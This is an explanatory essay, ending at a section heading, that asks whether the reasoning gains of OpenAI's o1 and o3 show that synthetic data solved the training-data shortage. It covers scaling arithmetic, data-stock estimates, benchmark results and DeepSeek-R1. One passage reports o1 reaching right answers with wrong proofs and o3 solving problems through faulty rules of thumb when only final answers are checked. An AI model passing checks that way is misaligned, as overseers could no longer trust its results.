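# Do the reasoning gains of OpenAI's o1 and o3 show that synthetic data has solved the data bottleneck?

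## The data shortage and the claim that reasoning models ended it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people have written, and the supply of that text is limited. A data bottleneck occurs when a lack of suitable training data, rather than a lack of computing power, limits further progress. One proposed solution is synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes. The idea gained a lot of credibility after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024 and announced the successor, o3, that December. Both models had learned from the reasoning they wrote while working through practice problems, and both were far better than earlier models at mathematics, science and programming. Some observers concluded that models could now make the training data they need.

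A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a token averages about 0.8 English words. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. This produces a base model. Researchers judge a base model by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Some publications call this loss log-perplexity.

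A base model only continues text, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to teach a model to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A model with a long training of this sort is called a reasoning model. The training needs problems and a way to score the answers, but nobody has to write out the reasoning by hand, which is why o1 and o3 looked like a solution to the data bottleneck.

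### Why more computing power needs more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can spend it on a bigger model or on more text. The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the total is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If C stays fixed, doubling the model halves the text it can learn from.

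Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to split computing power between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that doubling the parameters should mean doubling the tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same computing power as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), had received only one or two.

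Put D = 20N into the first formula and it becomes C = 0.3D², or

D = √(C / 0.3).

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 41 trillion tokens, for a model of some 2 trillion parameters. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations needs about 410 trillion tokens, for a model of some 20 trillion parameters. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in computing power takes only a tenfold increase in text. But computing power was growing about fourfold a year, and text about 2.5-fold, according to *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’* (O'Brien, 2024). That growth in text is somewhat more than the twofold increase the square root alone would require.

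Developers exceed the 20-to-1 ratio partly because it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so companies deliberately use more text than the ratio calls for, a practice known as overtraining. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture at Berkeley by a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, put the figure for recent large models at about 36 tokens per parameter. Most of these models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and counting only the parameters in use raises the ratio to 614.

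### How much text there is

The standard estimate of supply comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human-written text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that the largest training runs will use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028.

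The calculation starts from the size of the web. Google's index holds something like 250 billion pages, an average page carries about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues arrived at a median of 510 trillion raw tokens. They then adjusted this total down for quality and up for repetition. Much of the web is poor material, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes. Earlier experiments had put the maximum gain from repetition at between 3 and 15 times the original dataset, and the Epoch team capped it at 5 because the higher figures need an impractical number of passes. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion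 tokens and counting each one three times gives roughly 300 trillion.

The distinct text behind the 300 trillion figure may well come to 100 trillion tokens or fewer.

Set against the compute-optimal rule, the estimate looks like this:

| Training run (operations) | Parameters | Tokens needed | Share of a 300-trillion-token stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.5% |
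| 5 × 10²⁵ (roughly GPT-4, on Epoch's estimate) | 650 billion | 13 trillion | 4% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 14% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 136% |

Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner. A model trained at five times the recommended ratio of text to parameters uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same computing power. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers who did this would hit the limit a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used up the stock by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 by a factor of 10.

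Progress can also continue after the text runs out, because developers can keep enlarging the model while the text stays fixed. In Epoch's simple model of this approach, the gains are equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in computing power before they level off. The paper that gave the warning its best-known number also predicted that synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient learning would get around the limit.

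The estimate is a forecast from 2024, and Epoch's previous one proved far too low. In 2022 Epoch put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating data does less harm than people had thought, so Epoch raised its estimate about thirtyfold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and still expects the largest training runs to be able to use all of it before 2030. But it now concludes that data will not run out by 2030, "although human-generated text might", because developers can also use images, audio, video and synthetic data.

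Others think the shortage has already begun. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, describe pretraining as moving from being limited by computing power to being limited by text. They measure the shortage by the ratio of available text to the text that the compute-optimal rule requires. They put this ratio at around 10% for the next generation of models, because they expect those models to need a hundred times the computing power and ten times the text. That arithmetic works only if today's largest runs already use all the usable text. Epoch's figures suggest that some remains, at least for anyone who follows the 20-to-1 rule.

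The best-known statement of the problem, which includes no figures, came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. On December 13, 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, he told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Dastin (2024) reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* that he said computing power keeps growing but "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet". He also mentioned ways forward, including models that generate new data.

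Not everyone who trains these models saw a wall. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models and shared with Sutskever the award that led to the Vancouver talk, wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Tramel presents this remark alongside Sutskever's. The two can both be right if developers have found something to add to the one internet, such as synthetic data.

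### What is short, and what models can write

People who say data is running out can mean different things. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three shortages and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means there is too little data of the kinds that already exist, such as encyclopedia articles or programming exercises at the current level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means there is plenty of material on a skill but too little that shows the skill done well. For example, expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems are scarce because the web has many finished proofs but few records of how someone found them. A shortage of coverage means the data does not show a skill at all. Forethought's examples are operating machines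 in a factory and building a financial model in a spreadsheet, where the existing data contains finished spreadsheets but not the steps that led to them.

Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens measures the quantity of data. It accounts for quality only by filtering out bad pages, and it does not account for coverage. A method could therefore greatly improve the quality of mathematical data without changing the 2028 date.

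The difficulty with synthetic data is whether models learn anything from it, not how much of it they can produce. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year by Villalobos and colleagues' calculation. By comparison, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would need a year to write 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. But models that train repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. Much depends on how the synthetic text is produced, and there are three main ways to produce it.

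In the simplest method, a model rewrites existing documents. Tramel gives the example of a sentence stating that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The model rewords the sentence but keeps the state, year, amount and share. Yu and Xiong also convert documents into other forms, for example by turning a statement about where a forecasting method originated into a question and answer. Such rewriting adds no facts, and Yu and Xiong train their rewriting model not to add any. It is meant to get more learning out of the same human text, so it bears on the quantity of data. It also helps with quality where a tidy version replaces a messy one.

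Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on solutions written by a stronger one. Epoch AI points to Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which were both trained on examples of good reasoning, many of them synthetic, before their reinforcement learning began. Distillation is a cheap way to improve a weaker model, and it can supply quality and coverage that the weaker model lacked. But it requires a stronger model, so it alone cannot explain how the strongest model got its abilities.

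In the third way, which made o1 and o3 interesting, a model attempts a problem many times, a verifier checks which attempts are right, and the model learns from the result. The verifier may be a stored answer, a set of software tests, a program that checks proofs, another model or a person. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a problem with a known answer and three of them reach it. In rejection sampling, the developer trains the model on those three and discards the rest. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores all sixteen, and training shifts the model towards the three that passed. Although the model wrote every attempt, the verdicts on which ones succeeded give it new information. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works because checking an answer is easier than coming up with it.

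This does turn computing power into data, but each accepted solution also requires computing the failed attempts around it. People disagree about how far the method can go, because a model can only be rewarded for something it already does at least occasionally. Epoch AI mentions this as a possible limit of synthetic data in general, since models generate what they have learned to generate and some important abilities may lie outside that. It adds, however, that a generator can draw on more than what a base model usually produces.

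### Four claims in one

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was hopeful about synthetic data in 2023. Once a model can make good synthetic data, he said, "I think you should be alright" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025). A year later he sounded less sure, and told a United Nations event that it would be very strange if the best way to train a model were to generate "a quadrillion tokens of synthetic data" and feed them back in. Epoch's researchers wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming.

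In January 2025, after o3, the essayist Gwern turned this hope into an argument in a long comment under the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. Gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next model: "Every problem that an o1 solves is now ...". When o1 eventually reaches a right answer, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the successor on the clean transcript. The successor then reaches such answers more directly and can work on harder problems. Gwern based this argument on AlphaGo and its successors, programs that came to play the board game Go far better than any human, eventually by playing against themselves.

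Gwern was reconstructing what people at OpenAI seemed to believe, and he added a reservation that later retellings tend to omit. Until there is "real far transfer", meaning improvement in areas remote from the training problems, this kind of training might give test scores only a one-time boost, after which progress returns to its usual pace. Most work lacks the exact rules and unambiguous winner that Go has.

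The statement that reasoning models solved the data bottleneck really contains four claims, and they can be true or false separately:

1. The gains of reasoning models came from data that models generated.
2. Making that data took little new human data.
3. The method works beyond subjects where answers are easy to check.
4. It relieves the shortage of text for pretraining.

The first is uncertain, though it may seem obvious given how these models train. A reasoning model starts from a base model trained on trillions of tokens of human text, and it also uses more computing power on each answer. The base model might already have had some of the ability, and the later training might only have made it more reliable. Settling this requires comparing models before and after the later training, with the same number of tries for each.

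For the second, token counts can understate how much human work is needed. Reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers and yielded trillions of generated tokens, by an estimate that Epoch AI cites. But a problem with a reliable answer may be short and still take an expert a day to devise. Developers also need people to build RL environments, which are practice tasks with tools, a starting state and a grading rule. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds them for leading AI developers, told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits the work. One of the company's projects, on attacks that trick AI systems with hidden instructions, needs experienced attackers, who are in limited supply.

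Sceptics have focused on the third claim. An early essay for Epoch AI predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that more valuable abilities, such as reliably operating a computer, would come significantly later. According to Transformer, sceptics argue that a model that does not understand a messy real-world setting cannot write data that captures it, and will not come to understand the setting without that data. Their opponents reply that a sufficiently general way of learning would carry over from one field to the next. Success in mathematics is consistent with both views, so telling them apart requires evidence from work that cannot be checked exactly.

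The word "solved" most naturally suggests the fourth claim, but the gains of o1 and o3 provide the least evidence about it. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can make a model much better without adding to the text that the next base model needs. According to Forethought, a scarcity of good web text slowed progress in 2025, while new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. If that is right, developers found another source of progress while the shortage went on. If synthetic data had eased the shortage itself, base models trained with help from model-written text would reach a lower loss than the available human text would have allowed.

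The cases that follow are tests of these four claims, and one case can support the second, say, while telling against the fourth.

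## OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI published a good deal about the performance of o1 and o3 but very little about how it trained them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on September 12, 2024, describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought". OpenAI called the process highly data-efficient and said that the constraints on scaling it differ substantially from those on pretraining, but did not say what those constraints are.

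The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest, one plotted against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computing power used in answering each question. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

OpenAI did not disclose which problems o1 practised on, how many there were, who wrote them, what checked the answers, or how much human-written reasoning the model saw before it began to practise. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 names only broad kinds of training data: public internet text, material from partners, and whatever "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".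 That wording could cover a few thousand exam answers or solutions written by a large paid workforce. So o1 and o3 cannot show that reasoning training needs little new human data. The closest evidence is OpenAI's description of the training as "highly data-efficient", which it did not quantify.

### What the models gained

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its leading model without reasoning training. The tests included the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI ran each test with one attempt per question and again with 64, scoring the most common answer.

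| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

(The text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, not 9.3%.) o1 scored 93% on the AIME when OpenAI sampled 1,000 attempts per question and ranked them with a learned scoring function. On GPQA, o1 beat experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited, though OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect.

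o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA was uneven. The score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. A plausible reason is that long calculation helps more with physics questions, while biology questions depend more on knowing the fact. When people compared o1-preview's and GPT-4o's answers to open-ended requests, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

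The preview of o3, which OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024, improved on o1. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, it scored 88% on GPQA and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can each take an expert mathematician hours. The result that drew the most attention was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The puzzles are easy for people but had been very hard for language models, and GPT-4o had scored 5%.

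ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the foundation that runs the test, reports two results on 100 private puzzles. The o3 preview solved 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 a puzzle and $456,000 for the set. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The dollar figures for o3 are estimates that ARC Prize has since revised, because the preview never had its own price. The token counts are firmer, and they work out at about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs. The second run therefore gained its twelve percentage points by making 170 times as many attempts rather than by reasoning longer on each one.

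OpenAI had also trained this model on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version trained without those puzzles to test, so it could not say how much they had helped.

The version of o3 released to the public in April 2025 did worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that it solved 41% of the same private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it failed to return an answer to most puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor test, it scored under 3% at both low and medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, which had less computing power available per question, was not trained directly on ARC-AGI, and was tuned further for use as a product. Any of these differences could explain the drop. The 87.5% score came from a model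 that had trained on the puzzle format and had an enormous computing budget, so it is a poor guide to what reasoning training alone had produced.

### Training or thinking time

Synthetic data improves a model through training, but some of the gains of o1 and o3 may come from the computing power used to answer each question. A reasoning model uses far more of it than a standard model does, and a developer can add to that by sampling many answers and picking the best.

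The sources of the gains are easiest to separate in programming contests, because OpenAI published scores at several stages. The figures below are ratings on Codeforces, a site that hosts live contests, and come from OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI estimated the ratings by simulating contests that took place after the models' training data ended.

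| System | Rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% of competitors |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1, after further training | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, after more training on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection method | 2214 | 98% |
| Early version of o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

OpenAI built o1-ioi to enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students. Engineers designed its method for selecting programs by hand. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, along with test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on those inputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned score and the contest's public tests, and submitted up to 50 programs. On Codeforces, this method added 407 rating points, about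 three times the 134 added by the extra training.

At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Submitting fifty of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just over the gold-medal line of about 360. So the model could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but it could not reliably select them.

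OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions and none of the hand-built machinery. During training, o3 had learned a version of the trick. When a program was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple one and compared the outputs. OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning alone was enough. That slightly overstates the result, because OpenAI still drew 1,024 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computing power, and this version of o3 had seen more recent training data. Even so, the result is good evidence that training can replace a method people had designed.

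Heavy sampling can still reach the same scores. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The method was to generate many programs, group them by behaviour and rank the groups.

OpenAI (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*. It reported that o3 had used ten times more computing power than its predecessors in both training and thinking, and that o3 still beat o1 when the two had equal time and cost per answer. That comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two models, not of reinforcement learning alone, because o3 may have started from a better base model.

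#### A gain worth ten times the pretraining

Epoch AI measured the whole improvement by estimating how much more pretraining would have produced it. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark score for GPT models without reasoning training. They used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. The ratio was about nine on GPQA. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, it was around ten, with individual estimates between one and a hundred. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

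This is the best quantitative case that o1 got around the data shortage. Under the compute-optimal rule, ten times the compute requires √10, or about 3.2, times the text, so on these tests reasoning training substituted for roughly a tripling of the pretraining text. Epoch's researchers add in a footnote that the much larger pretraining runs implied by some of their estimates might be impossible because the text for them does not exist.

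Epoch's equivalence applies only to benchmark scores, though, and does not mean that OpenAI had a base model that predicts text as well as one trained on three times as much text. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined, reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones, and they showed barely any benefit on a test of creative writing and one of guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have short answers that are easy to mark, which is where reasoning models do best, so a survey of benchmarks will tend to overstate their advantage. The estimate could also be too low, because the method does not account for other improvements in how developers train models.

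The tenfold figure also includes the benefit of longer thinking. To separate this from the effect of training, Epoch compared two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. With the newer model's extended thinking switched off, about half the gain remained on a logarithmic scale, so training and thinking each contributed roughly a factor of three.

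Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, attributes less of the gain to training than Epoch does. In the essay *How well does RL scale*, he attributes most of the improvement from base model to reasoning model to longer thinking, and a smaller but notable part to training that helps even when the chain of thought stays the same length. The two estimates may differ mainly in how they classify the benefit of longer output. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Epoch's method counts the benefit of those tokens as training.

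In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the academic version of the essay, Ord calculates from OpenAI's own charts that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computing power to produce the same gain as 100 times more thinking. Such large increases in training were feasible at first because developers started from a very low base, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. After that, most further gains would have to come from longer and costlier answers.

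I don't think this shows that the generated data did little, because a model has to learn how to use a long chain of thought. GPT-4o gained only four points on the AIME from 64 attempts, and nothing suggests that a few more would have closed the gap to o1. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast recorded after o1's release, Lightman recalls the moment that convinced him. When the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back to look for another path. He had doubted that a system that predicts one token at a time would ever do this.

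### The bootstrapping argument

The argument so far concerns a single round of training. The stronger claim is that each model's output can be used to train the next, and Gwern's comment is the fullest early statement of it. Its steps are as follows.

1. A model that thinks for a long time reaches some answers that it could not have given straight away. Gwern credits Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, with the observation that even a short search, if it is effective, can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger.
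2. More searching soon stops helping. Extra time raises the score at once and then the curve flattens, so the developer needs a better model to guide the search. Gwern relies here on experiments that Andy Jones published in 2021 with game-playing programs.
3. The search has meanwhile produced what a better model can learn from: o1's correct solutions, with the dead ends cut out.
4. A successor trained on many such solutions reaches in a few steps what had taken its predecessor a long search. It need not have the same size or design, because any model able to learn from the transcripts will do.
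5. Given the same long thinking time, the successor solves harder problems, and those solutions train the model after it.

If each step works, the supply of good training data depends on computing power, and human writing matters only at the start. A company would also have little reason to sell its best model. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro when it could have used its computers to produce data for o3.

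AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, is the precedent. It learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, by playing games against itself. During each game, a neural network suggested promising moves, and a search explored what might follow and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the moves the search chose and to predict who would win. The better network let the next round of search explore good lines more deeply, and repeating this cycle made the program stronger than any human player. In Gwern's analogy, o1's long chain of thought corresponds to the search and the cleaned transcript to the improved move.

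Brown draws the same comparison in the Sequoia podcast, noting that AlphaGo, the earlier program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably weaker than the best humans when it had to move instantly. Thinking time mattered for AlphaGo as it does for o1, but AlphaGo had first learned from a large collection of human games, which Brown says got it started. AlphaZero later learned without human games and did better. The o-series models resemble AlphaGo more than AlphaZero, since they start from base models trained on human text, and nobody has shown how to do without that text.

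OpenAI has not said whether it trained o3 on cleaned-up solutions from o1, whereas DeepSeek published the recipe for R1. One reader in the thread doubted step 3 because they understood that models learn poorly from a chain of thought that has been reordered or cut down to its successful part. ARC Prize guessed instead that o3 searches among possible chains of thought while another model judges them, and that it depends on chains of thought written and labelled by human experts. If so, o3 could not have taught itself the way AlphaZero did. *o1 a technical primer* describes a simpler design with no separate search, in which reinforcement learning makes the model better at searching within its own chain of thought. OpenAI's account of o3 learning to test its own programs fits this design better, but it doesn't show how much human reasoning the model was trained on beforehand.

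Gwern added the caveat about far transfer in an edit, after the comment drew a response that Gwern considered absurd. The two sentences that Willison (2025) reposted on a widely read programming blog don't include the caveat. In the same edit, Gwern likened the possible one-time boost from o1's training to the boost from an earlier training method based on human ratings.

### Where the feedback comes from

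A reader of the comment soon asked what would judge a model's output when it summarises a book or writes a mathematical proof in English. In Go, the rules determine who won, with no effort and no error. Without an equivalent check for these other tasks, a later model could think for hours and end up with something worse than its first guess.

The first replies in the thread were about mathematics. One person pointed out that a final answer is easy to check, and that a second model can grade the individual steps, as in a project called rStar-Math. The questioner objected that an answer is easy to check only if somebody already has it, and that it is hard to see where the answer to a new problem would come from. The questioner added that a grading model has its own limits and so cannot improve the system beyond them. Others noted that rStar-Math had begun by copying from a much larger model,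 which one of them called a bit of a cheat.

People also suggested more inventive ways to check a model's work where no check seems to exist. A summary could be scored by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it. A model could also write simulations, say of a fusion reactor, which are hard to produce but easy to compare with how a real one behaves. Each of these checks measures something slightly different from what people want. For example, a summary that lets a machine rebuild the text may be a bad summary for a reader.

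Another reply was to have the model write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check line by line. Gwern thought it would be a mistake to require this from the start, because correct answers to hard problems are so rare early in training that the developer has to accept them however messy the reasoning. If one attempt in a thousand is useful, training can start, but if the developer also requires a perfect formal proof, there may be no useful attempts. The developer can become stricter later, starting with the easiest problems, once the model solves them reliably. The commenter who had expected translation into Lean to be simple tried it two months later, in early 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave up. Exact checkers have become far more useful to AI systems since then.

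However, checking only the final answer rewards faulty reasoning whenever it reaches the right answer. The questioner reported that o1 gave the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and that o3 had reportedly solved many FrontierMath problems using rules of thumb based on faulty reasoning. If only final answers are checked, the transcripts used to train the next model can contain bad arguments like these.

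The questioner concluded from this that o1 and o3 were "actually quite supervised". On this view, people had probably written both the questions and the answers, and would have to write ever harder ones for the models to improve further, so this kind of training could never reach far beyond the hardest problems people can answer. This is the most serious objection in the thread, and it depends on a fact OpenAI has not disclosed. However, the limit applies only where the sole check is a stored answer, since a proof checker can verify a solution to a previously unsolved problem, and a set of tests can verify a program nobody has written before.

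In the podcast, Brown had described this more generally as a gap between how hard a solution is to generate and how hard it is to verify. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. Naming the capital of Bhutan is as hard to check as to do, and two years of thought would not help. Many problems fall between these two, and the bootstrapping argument is strong for those that resemble sudoku but weak for those that resemble recalling a fact.

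Gwern, who is usually cited for the claim that o1 solved the data problem, came close to agreeing and doubted that the claim would hold for most subjects. Later in the thread, Gwern wrote that being very good at programming does not make a model a genius at booking plane tickets, and that OpenAI was probably wrong about how far its results would carry over. Even a proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Gwern did not dismiss OpenAI's confidence, for two reasons. First, models trained on sufficiently varied tasks have sometimes begun to generalise suddenly, as happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Second, complete mastery of mathematics and programming would be an enormous advance in itself, perhaps enough for AI systems to work out the rest.

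### How far reasoning training can grow

Even where checking is easy, the process needs computing power and a supply of suitable problems. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long developers could keep increasing both. An OpenAI chart had shown o3 using ten times the computing power of o1, almost certainly for the reasoning stage of training, and the two models were released only four months apart. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the absolute amounts, so Epoch used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1. It estimated that R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost around a million dollars. Pretraining R1's base model had cost five times as much. The largest training runs of any kind had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

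If o1 used about as much compute for reasoning training as R1, then o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and two more tenfold increases would take reasoning training past 10²⁶. At one increase every three to five months, that would take less than a year. After that, a developer could not increase reasoning training tenfold without multiplying its whole training budget, and total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year. Epoch therefore expected the growth of reasoning training to slow to that rate by about 2026, and thought that progress in reasoning might slow after that. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had described the same situation in January 2025, saying that companies were getting huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million, and were working quickly towards spending hundreds of millions and billions.

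The forecast about computing power is hard to check, because developers seldom publish what their reasoning training costs. The predicted slowdown in ability did not arrive in 2026, at least in subjects where answers are easy to verify. In mathematics, progress sped up. In programming, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), published in September, describes a training recipe and reports results on the 2025 and 2026 informatics olympiads. This does not refute Epoch's arithmetic, because Epoch allowed that better data or algorithms, rather than computing power, might have produced most of the gains so far. In that case, progress could continue after the growth in spending slowed.

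Epoch also thought developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough problems for reasoning training. The problems must be hard enough to teach the model something and varied enough that it learns more than one kind of trick, and the supply of these is limited. The 2026 olympiad recipe partly supports this concern. It uses synthetic reasoning data and reinforcement learning in which a model writes programs and a computer runs and scores them. But its pipeline also includes large-scale problem curation, so someone still has to assemble the problems.

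## DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training data was described

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, has published the fullest account of how a reasoning model gets its training data. It released the model, R1, for anyone to download in January 2025. That September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described each stage of the training in the journal *Nature*. A long supplement (DeepSeek, 2025) gives the number of problems and examples used.

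R1 performs about as well as o1, so it can serve as a proxy, but we can't infer from it how OpenAI trained o1. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2%. Their Codeforces ratings are 2029 and 2061, respectively. R1 also solved 75% of AIME 2025, a contest held after its training, against 80% for o1, so it had not simply memorised old questions. But different training can lead to similar scores. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which was trained partly on R1's output, does about as well as both, according to Epoch AI. R1 therefore shows that a fairly simple recipe is enough to reach o1's level, though OpenAI may have used a different one.

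### The base model

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Its training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so o1 could not have been a source.

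The pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek believes brought with it a significant volume of written-out reasoning. In DeepSeek's view, this reasoning made the later training possible, because the base model could already write plausible solutions and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

### R1-Zero and reinforcement learning alone

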